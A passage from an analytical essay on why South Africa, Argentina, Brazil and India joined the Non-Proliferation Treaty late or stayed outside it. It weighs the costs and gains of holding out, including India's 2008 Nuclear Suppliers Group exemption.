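China's delay probably harmed India most, since India faced a nuclear-armed Pakistan sooner than it might have otherwise. But joining earlier might not have stopped China from helping Pakistan's nuclear programme. The NPT provides no inspections to check whether a nuclear-weapon state is assisting another country's programme. In the mid-1990s, after China had joined, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for uranium-enrichment centrifuges.

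France's refusal to require full-scope safeguards also put the treaty's members at a disadvantage. Japan and Italy had opened their entire civilian nuclear industries to inspectors, while states outside the treaty could buy from France and submit only the purchased items to inspection. The main suppliers did not adopt the full-scope requirement as a group until 1992, after France had dropped its opposition. West Germany had also resisted the requirement until 1990, but the other suppliers would have struggled to enforce it without France, a major exporter.

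## Why did South Africa and Argentina join in the 1990s?

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in July 1991. Argentina joined in February 1995. It never had a bomb, but it had secretly built a uranium enrichment plant and kept inspectors out. Both states therefore had more to give up by joining than France and China, which kept their arsenals.

If governments stay outside a treaty to keep a programme, they should join once the programme has lost its value to them. A rival explanation is that new leaders wanted different things. In South Africa the two explanations are hard to separate, because the military threat receded less than a year before a new president took office. Argentina and Brazil allow a better test. Both gave up the freedom to build a bomb when they agreed to inspect each other, but Argentina joined the NPT three and a half years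 before Brazil.

### Six bombs

South Africa mined a lot of uranium, and in 1970 its prime minister, John Vorster, announced that its scientists had developed their own way of enriching it. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A pilot plant near Pretoria delivered its first highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs, in January 1978.

Accounts differ on when the South African government decided to build nuclear weapons. In a speech to a joint session of Parliament, De Klerk (1993) dated the decision to 1974 and cited Soviet expansion in southern Africa. Stumpf (1995), who worked for the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, describes a project to use nuclear explosions in construction that officially turned to weapons only in about 1977. Between those dates, Portugal left Angola and Mozambique, and Cuban troops arrived in Angola with Soviet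 support. If Stumpf is right, the work began before the threat that later justified it, so the end of the threat might not have been enough to stop it.

By 1977 South Africa had two usable test shafts in the Kalahari Desert. A Soviet satellite spotted the site that July, and South Africa abandoned it under American and Soviet pressure. In April 1978 the government adopted a three-stage strategy. First, it would neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If foreign troops threatened its territory, it would privately tell the United States or another power about the bomb, hoping that power would intervene on its side. If that failed, it would reveal the bomb publicly, perhaps with an underground test. South Africa never went beyond the first stage.

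South Africa's state arms company, Armscor, finished its first nuclear device in 1982 and added another about every eighteen months, according to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999). In September 1985 President P.W. Botha limited the programme to seven devices. Six were complete when the programme ended.

### What the bombs and the isolation cost

The bombs were cheap. Stumpf puts the total cost at under 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. The rand had lost much of its value by 1995, so the dollar cost at the time of spending was probably higher than that. The Wilson Center's *South Africa's Nuclear Deterrent Programme and Non-Proliferation Policy* (1993), the record of a workshop in Zimbabwe, gives a cost of 700 to 800 million rand and a staff of about 400 at any one time.

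Isolation was expensive for South Africa. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for the country's research reactor, and it kept the advance payment until 1981. In 1978 Congress tightened the rules on nuclear exports, and the United States refused to release uranium it had already enriched for Koeberg, South Africa's first nuclear power station, but still charged the electricity company, Eskom, for the enrichment. Eskom got permission to sell the uranium only in 1984 and lost a substantial sum.

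South Africa's uranium exports were also at risk. The United States had banned imports of South African uranium in 1986, and the South African government feared that European and Asian buyers would do the same. The CIA's *South Africa* (1988), an assessment of whether the country would join the NPT, valued uranium exports from South Africa and Namibia, which South Africa then controlled, at about $500 million a year. That was perhaps twenty times the yearly cost of the bombs.

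However, joining the treaty would have removed only some of these losses. The CIA traced South Africa's troubles in the IAEA to apartheid, the mining of Namibian uranium and the refusal to accept full-scope safeguards, and thought accession would settle only the dispute over safeguards. Stumpf recalls that the government considered accession worthless without political reform. A government deciding whether to join should count only the losses that joining would remove, and for South Africa these were probably modest until apartheid began to end.

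Stumpf also argues that the American fuel cut-off backfired because it pushed South Africa further towards the bomb and deprived Washington of what little influence it had. But he had an interest in blaming others, and South Africa had begun building its pilot plant five years before the cut-off. The cut-off better explains why South Africa built a second, larger plant to fuel Koeberg than why it moved towards the bomb.

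### Hinting at accession

In 1987, Botha's government avoided suspension from the IAEA without joining the NPT. In June the agency's board recommended that member states suspend South Africa. On 21 September, as they gathered in Vienna for the annual conference, Botha announced that South Africa was ready to negotiate on joining the treaty and hoped to sign soon. He added that the nature of the talks would depend on the outcome of the conference. Nigeria's resolution to suspend South Africa was dropped, and the members postponed the question for a year.

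The CIA thought this was partly a stalling tactic. South Africa often agreed to talks and then set conditions the other side was unlikely to meet, as it had over Namibian independence. But the agency also reported that the cabinet had decided in January 1988 to go ahead with consultations on the treaty, over the objections of the defence minister, Magnus Malan. In July South Africa asked for talks with the treaty's three depositaries, and the talks began in Vienna the next month.

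A hint like Botha's reduces a government's losses from staying outside the treaty while it keeps its programme, but only as long as other governments believe the hint. The Soviet Union had opposed South Africa's suspension in 1987, and American diplomats reported that Moscow would not do so again unless it saw some concrete progress.

The CIA predicted that Botha would join after the municipal elections of October 1988 and then hide some of his highly enriched uranium so that South Africa could still build a weapon. Both predictions were wrong, since Botha never joined and his successor destroyed the bombs. The forecast is still useful evidence about Botha, because the agency already thought the Soviet threat had diminished but expected his government to keep the nuclear option on account of South Africa's isolation.

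### The decision to dismantle

South African troops had fought Angolan and Cuban forces to a stalemate in southern Angola in 1987. On 22 December 1988, South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed an agreement that provided for Namibia's independence and the withdrawal of 50,000 Cuban troops from Angola. Botha had a stroke the following month and resigned in August 1989. In September his successor, F.W. de Klerk, told senior advisers that South Africa had to dismantle both apartheid and its nuclear weapons to end its isolation.

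In November 1989 De Klerk approved a plan to dismantle the weapons, and the pilot enrichment plant closed on 1 February 1990. Engineers began dismantling the first bomb in July. De Klerk chose to have the devices dismantled one at a time so that South Africa would keep some deterrent until the last one. Removing half of every device first would have disarmed the country sooner.

South Africa joined the treaty seventeen months after the plant closed. In *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, Van Wyk and Möser (2019) attribute this delay partly to de Klerk's fear that the right wing would accuse him of selling out. They also argue that his government used the dismantling to bargain for the return of its place in the IAEA and for African cooperation on nuclear technology. In *South African Movement towards NPT Signature, 1990–1991*, Möser (2024) describes how the strategy widened to include the region.

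The South African government wanted the neighbouring "frontline" states to join as well, with some success. Mozambique acceded in 1990, and Zambia and Tanzania did so in the two months before South Africa. Zimbabwe followed in September 1991, but Angola did not join until 1996. Niel Barnard, then head of the intelligence service, recalled a "wish list" of rewards from Western governments, but South Africa never sent it to Washington or London.

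The timing of South Africa's accession probably depended more on how quickly it dismantled its weapons than on bargaining. It could hardly promise not to possess nuclear weapons while it still had some, and it acceded within about two weeks of finishing the dismantling.

### What had changed, and what South Africa had learned

The settlement in Angola fits the timing best. It removed the main threat eleven months before de Klerk approved the plan, and he listed it first when he gave parliament his reasons. He also cited the end of the Cold War and the fall of the Berlin Wall. But two months before the Wall fell, he had told his advisers what he wanted, and the Soviet Union did not collapse until December 1991, five months after South Africa acceded. The Soviet Union's earlier retreat from southern Africa is therefore a better explanation than its collapse.

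The evidence conflicts on whether the coming transfer of power influenced South Africa's decision to disarm and join. A record of a lunch in November 1989 shows that the Atomic Energy Corporation wanted the country to join quickly in case the African National Congress (ANC) took over the government. Barnard later called the prospect of an ANC government with the bomb an important reason for dismantling it, but Van Wyk and Möser note that de Klerk never gave this reason. Stumpf denied that de Klerk feared the ANC would act irresponsibly, and said that handing over the weapons would have complicated an already difficult transition.

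It would have been an awkward reason to give in public, so his silence proves little. A government that expects its opponents to inherit a weapon has less reason to preserve it. The bomb could therefore have lost most of its value to the government while remaining valuable to South Africa.

South Africa's decade with the bomb had also given its foreign ministry reasons to doubt the weapon's value. In an unsigned memorandum of September 1988, probably written by the minister, Pik Botha, or his senior official, the ministry argued that leaving others uncertain whether South Africa had the bomb had not deterred ANC attacks, boycotts or sanctions, and had instead brought more pressure. It could not think of a useful target in the thinly populated countries nearby, and warned that confirming the bomb's existence might provoke the superpowers into attacking first.

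Much of this was foreseeable in 1978. The ministry made its case a year before de Klerk took over, but P.W. Botha did not act on it. Pik Botha recalled urging the new president to release Nelson Mandela and dismantle the weapons, and de Klerk did both. Officials had already learned that the deterrent was not working, but the government acted on that only under a president who wanted to end the country's isolation.

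None of this was information about the treaty, such as how inspectors would behave, so South Africa was not waiting to find out whether the NPT worked.

### Disclosure and inspection

South Africa did not disclose its bombs when it joined the treaty, which requires new members to declare their nuclear material and facilities but not their past weapons work. It signed a safeguards agreement on 16 September 1991 and submitted its inventory on 30 October. According to the workshop record, officials kept quiet because the country was in a political transition and because they feared harsh treatment while the IAEA was preoccupied with Iraq's secret weapons programme. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, argues that de Klerk was also anxious not to antagonise the Conservative Party, and waited until white voters had backed his reforms in a referendum in March 1992.

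By then the ANC and the United States suspected that South Africa was hiding bomb components and enriched uranium. On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about the six bombs and opened the programme's sites and records to inspectors. He complained that the suspicions were harming the country's nuclear exports. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), written the next day, interprets the speech as an attempt to end scrutiny at home and abroad.

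Inspectors had to establish whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had made. They compared the uranium that went into the pilot plant with what came out, but most of the uranium-235 was in hundreds of cylinders of waste that nobody had measured accurately. Operators would have had to mix the contents of each cylinder for two weeks before taking a reliable sample. In September 1992 the IAEA reported an apparent discrepancy. A year later, after checking the operating records, it concluded that the plant's possible output was consistent with South Africa's declaration.

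That conclusion depended on cooperation that the treaty did not require. In 1988 the CIA had warned that the IAEA would have to accept a South African declaration at face value. South Africa instead let inspectors go anywhere at any time, "within reason". Stumpf says outside pressure during the investigation might have derailed the process in other circumstances.

South Africa kept some of the means to build new bombs after it dismantled its old ones. It destroyed the hardware and design documents but kept the highly enriched uranium, under inspection, to make medical isotopes. It also had people who knew how to build a bomb.

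In return, South Africa took its seat at the IAEA's annual conference in September 1991, after twelve years away. The United States lifted its nuclear sanctions, and South Africa joined an African programme for nuclear cooperation. De Klerk said that none of this would have been possible without accession. He was probably right, but political reform was also necessary and may have contributed more.

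### Argentina's objection to the treaty

Argentina complained from 1968 that the NPT barred other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons but let the nuclear-weapon states keep theirs. It also wanted to keep the right to explode nuclear devices for peaceful purposes such as excavation, a right the NPT denies to non-nuclear-weapon states. It signed the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, but for similar reasons did not ratify it.

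There is no firm evidence that any Argentine government ordered a bomb, so Robichaud's claim in Asterisk that the country had an active weapons programme is doubtful. Argentina's atomic energy commission, which naval officers ran for much of this period, worked mostly on power reactors and their fuel. But the country kept the means to make bomb material, whether or not it ever meant to use them.

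That independence made nuclear technology more expensive and harder for Argentina to get. In 1979 it chose a West German firm to build its third power reactor and a Swiss firm to build a plant for the heavy water that this type of reactor needs. Canada had reportedly offered to do both for several hundred million dollars less, but demanded full-scope safeguards. After the 1978 law, the United States also stopped supplying enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors, and Argentina turned to the Soviet Union and China for some of what it needed.

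The embargo also gave the commission a reason to enrich its own uranium. On 18 November 1983, three weeks before the military government left office, the commission's head, Carlos Castro Madero, announced that Argentina had secretly built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia. The plant never worked well and produced very little, so it probably added more to Argentina's prestige than to its ability to make a bomb. There seems to be no reliable figure for the programme's total cost.

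### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Brazil was both Argentina's main rival and its closest ally against the NPT. In its 1988 assessment, the CIA expected both countries to resist making NPT membership a condition of IAEA membership. Brazil's armed forces had their own secret nuclear projects, and the navy's scientists had learned to enrich uranium by 1987. But relations had been improving since the two governments settled a quarrel over river dams in 1979. Argentina's military president told his Brazilian counterpart about the Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant before the public announcement.

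Raúl Alfonsín, the civilian who became president in December 1983, put the atomic energy commission under civilian control. In 1987 he showed Pilcaniyeu to Brazil's president, José Sarney, who invited him to a Brazilian enrichment site the next year. Such visits made it harder for either country to hide a large programme from the other, though they could not prove that neither was working on a bomb.

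Each government learned the fact that mattered most to its country's security, but neither needed to stay outside the NPT to learn it. If both had joined, inspectors would have gathered similar information for them.

In August 1990 West Germany, the main reactor supplier to Argentina and Brazil, said it would require full-scope safeguards, so both countries risked losing parts and fuel. That November Presidents Carlos Menem of Argentina and Fernando Collor of Brazil agreed to set up a joint system for checking nuclear material. In July 1991 the two countries renounced all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones, and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. That December both countries and ABACC signed an agreement with the IAEA that put all their nuclear material under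 international inspection as well.

Argentina and Brazil had accepted the main duties of NPT members without joining the treaty or appearing to give in to it. Their joint agency treated them as equals, while the NPT would have placed them permanently below the five nuclear-weapon states.

| Step | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Announced that it could enrich uranium | November 1983 | September 1987 |
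| Agreed to mutual inspections | July 1991 | July 1991 |
| Became fully bound by the Treaty of Tlatelolco | January 1994 | May 1994 |
| Came under full-scope IAEA safeguards | March 1994 | March 1994 |
| Joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1994 | 1996 |
| Acceded to the NPT | February 1995 | September 1998 |

### Why Brazil joined later

By March 1994 Argentina and Brazil had given up almost the same things, so differences between their nuclear programmes can't explain why Argentina joined the NPT eleven months later and Brazil took four and a half years.

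The difference was mainly in foreign policy. Menem took office in July 1989, during hyperinflation, and made close relations with the United States central to his presidency. He sent ships to the Gulf War, left the Non-Aligned Movement and scrapped a missile project that the United States disliked. He saw joining the NPT as another way to show that Argentina had become a reliable partner. Joining by February 1995 also gave Argentina a vote at the extension conference that spring.

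Brazil's diplomats had criticised the treaty for as long as Argentina's had, but Brazil's leaders took longer than Argentina's to overrule them. Collor, who in 1990 had publicly closed a shaft that the military had dug for nuclear tests, resigned during his impeachment in 1992. His successor, Itamar Franco, was more nationalist. Fernando Henrique Cardoso, who became president in 1995, asked Congress to approve the treaty in 1997. By then the only other states outside it were Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan.

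Brazil lost very little by delaying its accession to the NPT. Two years before it joined the treaty, it was admitted to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the group of exporters that had shut out states without full-scope safeguards. Its navy could keep developing a submarine reactor, which the treaty permits. Brazil also gained little from the delay, other than continuing a protest that hardly any other government still made.

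Argentina mostly gained reputation by joining the NPT. Its state-owned reactor builder, INVAP, won a contract in 2000 to supply a research reactor to Australia, which would probably have been reluctant to buy from a country outside the treaty. But INVAP had already sold reactors to Algeria and Egypt, so Argentina did not need the NPT to find customers.

### Lost value or new aims?

These two explanations are hard to test because a programme's value depends on what a government wants. A bomb may be useful to a president who plans to withstand sanctions but a burden to one who wants them lifted. If every change of aims counts as a change in value, any government that gives up a programme will seem to have done so because the programme lost its value, and that explanation can't be proved wrong. A fairer test would count only changes outside the government, such as the departure of Cuban troops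 from Angola.

The external change in South Africa was large but probably not enough by itself to explain why it gave up the bomb. Between June and October 1988, while diplomats were negotiating peace in Angola, Armscor went back to the Kalahari to check that a test shaft was still usable. It also planned to replace the devices by 2000. Botha had a stroke only weeks after the peace agreement, so nobody can know what he would have done later. De Klerk told Möser that the changed situation had left potential opponents without arguments for keeping the bomb. This suggests that peace made his decision easier to carry out, but that he had his own reasons for it.

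Argentina's return to democracy was not enough to make it join. Alfonsín distrusted the military and opened the Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant to Brazil, but he refused to join the NPT or ratify the Treaty of Tlatelolco. The reduced threat from Brazil does not explain the timing well either, because the threat had been declining for a decade before Menem accepted full inspections in 1990 and 1991. Lack of money, German pressure and Menem's wish for American approval are better explanations.

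The theory of waiting explains less of South Africa's decision than it first seems to, because the country's leaders did not think joining was worthwhile until 1989, and then they moved quickly. It is unclear whether they also waited for the benefits to exceed the costs by the margin in McDonald and Siegel's model, because within about a year the bomb lost most of its usefulness and the rewards for joining rose.

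## What has staying outside the NPT cost India, and what has it gained?

India has refused to join the NPT since 1968, at first to remain able to build a bomb and later to keep the bombs it had built. South Africa, by contrast, gave up its bombs to join. For thirty years India's leaders called their policy "keeping the nuclear option open", which is close to the language of option theory. India lost most of its nuclear trade for 34 years because of this policy, then regained much of it in 2008 without joining.

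### The refusal

China tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. India's negotiators wanted a treaty that would bind the nuclear powers to reduce their own arsenals, and in 1965 the General Assembly accepted that the treaty should balance the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear states. The American and Soviet drafts lacked that balance. India called the result discriminatory, and one of its delegates described the limits on peaceful nuclear explosions as "atomic apartheid".

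India also sought guarantees against nuclear attack. In April 1967 L.K. Jha, the prime minister's secretary, visited Moscow, Washington and London to ask for them, but came back without any that India considered credible. The three governments preferred a Security Council resolution that covered only members of the treaty. *The Making of a ‘Ship-to-Mouth’ Nuclear Power* argues that President Johnson's administration wanted to prevent an Indian bomb but wouldn't do what was necessary, partly because it expected India to build one eventually.

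The Government of India's *Evolution of India's Nuclear Policy*, a paper presented to parliament in May 1998, gives the failure to obtain guarantees as the reason for India's refusal. Indian records from April 1968 complicate this explanation. Kumar (2020), in *NPT@50*, describes a note in which M.A. Husain, India's representative at the Geneva talks, advised the government not to dwell on the Chinese threat, partly because the nuclear powers might respond by offering more assurances. A committee of senior officials then recommended that India's delegates vote for stronger disarmament clauses and say that even these did not go far enough.

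By that month, officials had already planned how to turn down any improvement, so India's public conditions were not its real ones. The conditions may have been sincere in 1965, or even when Jha set out in 1967. The Indian magazine Frontline reports lasting doubts about his mission and notes that India never proposed its own text for a guarantee.

The instructions to India's delegates also referred to keeping options open. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi warned parliament on 5 April 1968 that refusing to sign might mean "the stoppage of aid and stoppage of help". Her government therefore expected to lose foreign help and accepted this, but for six years it lost little. Canada continued to help India build reactors in Rajasthan, and the first started up in 1972.

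### An option that could expire

Historians disagree about whether India, when it refused to sign the NPT in 1968, was keeping open the option of building a bomb or had already decided to build one. *The Making of a ‘Ship-to-Mouth’ Nuclear Power* treats the refusal as a tacit decision to build. Joshi's Wilson Center working paper, which draws on government archives from 1964 to 1970, finds that India had not decided on a full weapons programme. Joshi's reading fits later events rather better, because India exploded one device in 1974 and then did not test again for 24 years.

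In a debate recorded in the Rajya Sabha's *Nuclear Tests in Pokhran* (1998), a member of India's upper house recalled that nearly seven successive prime ministers had wanted to keep nuclear options open. By the 1990s, talk of keeping options open had become partly a euphemism. By most accounts India could deliver a nuclear weapon by about 1990, so the options it still had open were to test again and declare itself a nuclear power.

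The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty threatened that remaining choice. India refused to sign it in 1996 because, the government explained, the ban would have held the country's nuclear potential at "an unacceptably low level". The 1998 paper argues that self-restraint was eroding the option and that the tests of 11 and 13 May prevented this. Similarly, under the theory of waiting, someone whose option is about to expire should use it if it is worth using at all.

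The government gave that explanation two weeks after the tests, when it was defending its decision. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which led the government, had campaigned on a promise to add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal, and it tested within two months of taking office. The test ban explains why the choice became urgent in the late 1990s, but the election probably explains why India tested in May 1998.

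### What the cut-off did to India

The NPT opened for signature eighteen months after its 1967 cut-off for nuclear-weapon states, so India could not then have qualified by hurrying its first test. A later cut-off would have given any state close to a bomb a reason to test quickly. The 1967 date removed that incentive, but it also meant that the treaty offered nothing to a state that tested anyway.

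India could still have joined the NPT immediately after its 1974 explosion, but only by renouncing all nuclear explosives, including those it called peaceful, and accepting full-scope safeguards. As its programme grew, India would have had to give up more to join. In 1968 it would have given up the possibility of building nuclear explosives, and in 1975 a proven ability to build them. It would now have to dismantle an arsenal that outside estimates put at about 180 warheads in 2025. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*, an industry body's survey, calls this politically impossible.

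Each decade India stayed outside the NPT made joining less attractive, until the option to join, which waiting would normally preserve, was worth almost nothing. Pakistan, which first tested a nuclear weapon in 1998, is in the same position.

India may also have missed a chance to restrain Pakistan. In 1979 Pakistan proposed that both countries join the treaty together. India declined because China would have kept its bombs. Pakistan could safely make the offer if it expected India to refuse, so the offer is weak evidence that both countries would have joined.

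### Counting the costs

Most of the costs came from the 1974 explosion and later changes in export rules rather than directly from the refusal to sign. India had made the plutonium for its device in CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had given it for peaceful purposes. According to Martin's *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation*, Canada suspended nuclear cooperation at once and ended it in May 1976, after talks on stricter safeguards failed. India had to finish the second Rajasthan reactor largely on its own, and the reactor started up in 1980, eight years after the first.

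The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. After a two-year grace period, the rule also applied to existing agreements. The United States had promised in 1963 to fuel two Indian reactors at Tarapur for thirty years. In 1980 the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let one disputed shipment go ahead, and in 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

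France, and later China, supplied fuel for India's Tarapur reactors. Both were still outside the NPT when France took over as supplier, so other holdouts made it easier for India to stay outside the treaty. Supplying Tarapur became harder after the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its full-scope safeguards rule in 1992. Russia began fuelling the plant in 2001, stopped in 2004 in deference to the group and resumed in 2006.

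India's nuclear power grew slowly. By 2008 it had about 4.1 gigawatts (GW) of reactor capacity. South Korea, which ratified the NPT in 1975 and opened its first power station almost a decade after India's, had more than 17 GW. India was also running short of uranium. The World Nuclear Association reports that Indian reactors produced 85% of their potential output in 2001–02 but only 40% in 2008. At the earlier rate, they would have generated about 16 billion kilowatt-hours more in 2008, or roughly 2% of the country's electricity.

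Isolation was only one cause of the slow growth of Indian nuclear power. India could have mined more of its own uranium, but local opposition delayed new mines. Gupta and Ramana (The India Forum, 2019) argue that India's Atomic Energy Commission set targets it could not meet in order to stay relevant to political leaders. Their argument looks stronger now, because after eighteen years of access to foreign suppliers India has only 8.78 GW of capacity. The target set in about 2004 was 20 GW by 2020. Argentina and Brazil, which joined the NPT in the 1990s, have just five power reactors between them. Exclusion probably made Indian nuclear power later and more expensive, but signing the treaty would not by itself have given India a programme like South Korea's.

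The sanctions after the 1998 tests were broad but mild in effect. The United States ended about $21 million of development aid, banned arms sales and, with its allies, held up more than $1 billion of lending by the World Bank and similar institutions. Japan, then India's largest donor, froze new loans. The delayed lending came to about a quarter of 1% of India's national income. In August 1998 India raised $4.2 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad. President Bush lifted the remaining American sanctions in September 2001, when he wanted India's and Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

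The greater harm from the tests may have been to India's security. Pakistan answered with its own tests before the end of May 1998, and a year later the two countries fought a short war in Kashmir. Pakistan already had an undeclared nuclear capability, so India's tests did not create the threat, but they gave Pakistan an excuse to declare it.

### The exemption of 2008

In July 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to restore civil nuclear trade. Congress had to change American law, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had to agree by consensus to lift its 1992 rule. India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and put fourteen reactors under safeguards, eight more than it had already accepted. It kept the rest, including a fast breeder reactor that can make plutonium, outside safeguards. Singh's government nearly fell when his communist allies abandoned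 him over the plan.

When the Nuclear Suppliers Group met in Vienna in September 2008, Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and others wanted trade to end automatically if India held another nuclear test, and wanted to bar sales of equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. India demanded a "clean" exemption. Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* describes three days of American pressure, after which the last objectors gave in. India's foreign minister had repeated the country's pledge not to test, and the suppliers agreed to state that their decision was based on India's commitments.

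*Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) lets the group's members sell nuclear goods to India for peaceful use in inspected civilian plants. It lists India's promises, including its moratorium on testing and its support for a treaty to end production of bomb material, but does not say that a test would end trade. Squassoni (2008) points out in *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* that American law requires the United States to end nuclear trade with India after a test, though a president could seek to waive that requirement. France and Russia could go on selling. New Zealand declared that it would consider the waiver void if India tested, but under the consensus rule a single supplier could prevent the group from acting.

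The exemption still changed India's choices. Before 2008, a new test would have put little nuclear trade at risk, but now India could lose fuel for most of its reactors if it tested. The suppliers could offer India something unavailable under the NPT because they can rewrite their own guidelines by consensus.

### What India has, and what it still lacks

India has gained most from imported fuel. By July 2017 its fourteen inspected reactors were running at full capacity on imported uranium, which left domestic uranium for its uninspected reactors. The two biggest suppliers that had refused to trade with countries outside the treaty also agreed to trade with India. Australia agreed in 2014 to sell it uranium, and Japan signed a cooperation agreement in 2016. Canada, which had banned nuclear trade with India in 1976, completed a deal in 2012, as Physics Today's *Canada finalizes deal to allow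 nuclear fuel exports to India* (2012) reported.

India has gained much less in reactors. Every foreign-built reactor now operating there comes from a deal made before the 1992 rule, including the two large Russian units at Kudankulam, which Moscow agreed to supply in 1988. Russia is building four more at the site. Western companies stayed away because a 2010 Indian law, passed with the 1984 Bhopal chemical disaster in mind, let the operator of a power station sue its suppliers after an accident. The law would have caused the same problem if India had been a member of the treaty.

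In December 2025 India replaced that law with the SHANTI Act, which also lets private companies own and run nuclear plants. The leader of an American industry delegation that visited in May 2026 told the Press Trust of India that the new act, as the industry understood it, dealt with the liability problem (ETV Bharat, *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US*, 2026). The US government had already authorised Holtec, an American company, in March 2025 to share small-reactor designs with firms in India. India wants 100 GW of nuclear capacity by 2047, more than eleven times what it has, though its record on targets is a reason for doubt. Without the exemption, it could not legally buy most of the foreign equipment and fuel such a plan needs.

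| Benefit or duty | Non-nuclear-weapon member of the NPT | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign reactors and fuel | Yes | Yes, for inspected civilian plants | From China only |
| Enrichment and reprocessing technology | Possible, under strict conditions | No, under the suppliers' 2011 rules | No |
| Inspection | All nuclear material | Civilian plants that India lists | A few plants, mostly foreign-supplied |
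| Nuclear weapons | Forbidden | About 180 | About 170 |
| Seat in the Nuclear Suppliers Group | Open to exporters | Applied in 2016, not admitted | Applied in 2016, not admitted |
| Vote at NPT review conferences | Yes | No | No |

In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules so that only NPT members may buy enrichment and reprocessing technology, and India lost part of what it thought it had won. Since 2016 India has joined three other export-control groups, which cover missiles, conventional arms, and chemical and biological goods. It is still trying to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* reports Slovakia's support in June 2026. China has blocked the application, arguing that members should belong to the NPT. A seat would let India help write the rules and veto any exemption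 for Pakistan.

### Pakistan without an exemption

Canada ended nuclear cooperation with Pakistan in December 1976, although Pakistan had not tested a nuclear device. In 1990 the United States cut off most aid to Pakistan, worth several hundred million dollars a year, because the US president could no longer certify that Pakistan had no bomb. Pakistan asked for the same deal as India and did not get it. A.Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme, had admitted in 2004 to passing technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and few suppliers would have trusted Pakistan with more nuclear technology.

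Pakistan nevertheless added reactors quickly. China built five more there after 2008, raising capacity from under 0.5 GW to more than 3 GW. Nuclear power now supplies about a sixth of Pakistan's electricity, compared with 2% to 3% of India's. China claims an agreement it made before joining the suppliers' group in 2004 covers the sales. Other members objected, but under the consensus rule they couldn't block the sales.

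This makes the exemption look less valuable than its supporters and critics assumed. But Pakistan depends on one seller, has no choice of price or technology, and has far less access than India to the world uranium market.

### Does holding out pay?

If India's aim was to have both the bomb and nuclear trade, it did well out of refusing to join the NPT, but the trade came very late. At a discount rate of 4% a year, a benefit that arrives 34 years after the 1974 test is worth about 26% of what it would have been worth in 1974. Nobody in Delhi could have counted on that trade in 1968, when Gandhi was warning parliament about lost aid. India held out to keep the option of building weapons, and the exemption that allowed the trade was mostly unplanned.

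India's size seems to have mattered a great deal. Varadarajan (2008), who reported from Vienna, thought India's growing economy and energy needs had attracted commercial interests. The Bush administration also wanted India as a counterweight to China. These advantages were weaker for other states outside the treaty. Israel had close American ties and no smuggling scandal like Khan's, but the suppliers did not adopt the criteria it suggested in 2007, which would have opened nuclear trade to it as well.

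India's record of keeping its nuclear technology from spreading probably also helped. *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008) presented the exemption as recognition of that record. One exemption and two refusals are too few to show how much was due to India's size and how much to its conduct. Israel's attempt suggests that a small state with a clean record would be unwise to expect the same treatment.

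### Did the exemption make membership worth less?

On the day of the decision, Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called it "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Critics mainly objected that it was unfair to members, who had accepted full-scope safeguards partly to get nuclear trade. India now had that trade while keeping its military plants closed to inspectors, which made membership worth less.

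The critics also objected that the exemption broke a promise made in 1995. At the conference that made the NPT permanent, the parties agreed that new nuclear sales should require full-scope safeguards. Non-nuclear-weapon states gave up their chance to let the treaty lapse, and they could not take back that consent when the suppliers, all of them parties, set the safeguards condition aside for India in 2008. This seems the strongest part of the case against the exemption, even though the 1995 decision on sales was a political promise and not a treaty duty.

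The Arms Control Association also warned that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs and that Pakistan would respond in kind. Since 2008, India's arsenal has grown from roughly 60 warheads to about 180, and Pakistan's from roughly 60 to about 170. But Pakistan's grew about as fast without an exemption, and a reactor that makes plutonium for weapons needs far less uranium than a fleet of power stations. The imports have therefore probably had little effect on India's arsenal, though nobody outside the Indian government can check.

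Supporters replied that India was never going to disarm, so withholding trade from it achieved nothing. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, called the exemption a "very big step forward for the nonproliferation framework". Inspectors gained access to eight more reactors, and India promised to follow the suppliers' export rules. The IAEA's leadership also welcomed the deal.

Events since 2008 mostly support the reply, at least on membership. No party has left the NPT to seek similar terms, and leaving would be a poor way to get them, because the suppliers have not repeated India's exemption for any other state. Almost every state that might have waited had already joined by 2008. Damage is more likely when the nuclear powers ask members for something extra. In December 2008 Brazil's new defence strategy ruled out any further non-proliferation duties, though it cited slow disarmament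 as the reason, and Brazil had itself joined the consensus to exempt India.

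## Do states usually delay to keep their options, or for other reasons?

India, South Africa and China stayed outside the NPT to keep options that membership would have removed. Most states that joined late had no such reason. More than fifty states were still outside the treaty in 1975, but Robichaud names only six that had active weapons programmes and declined to join at the start.

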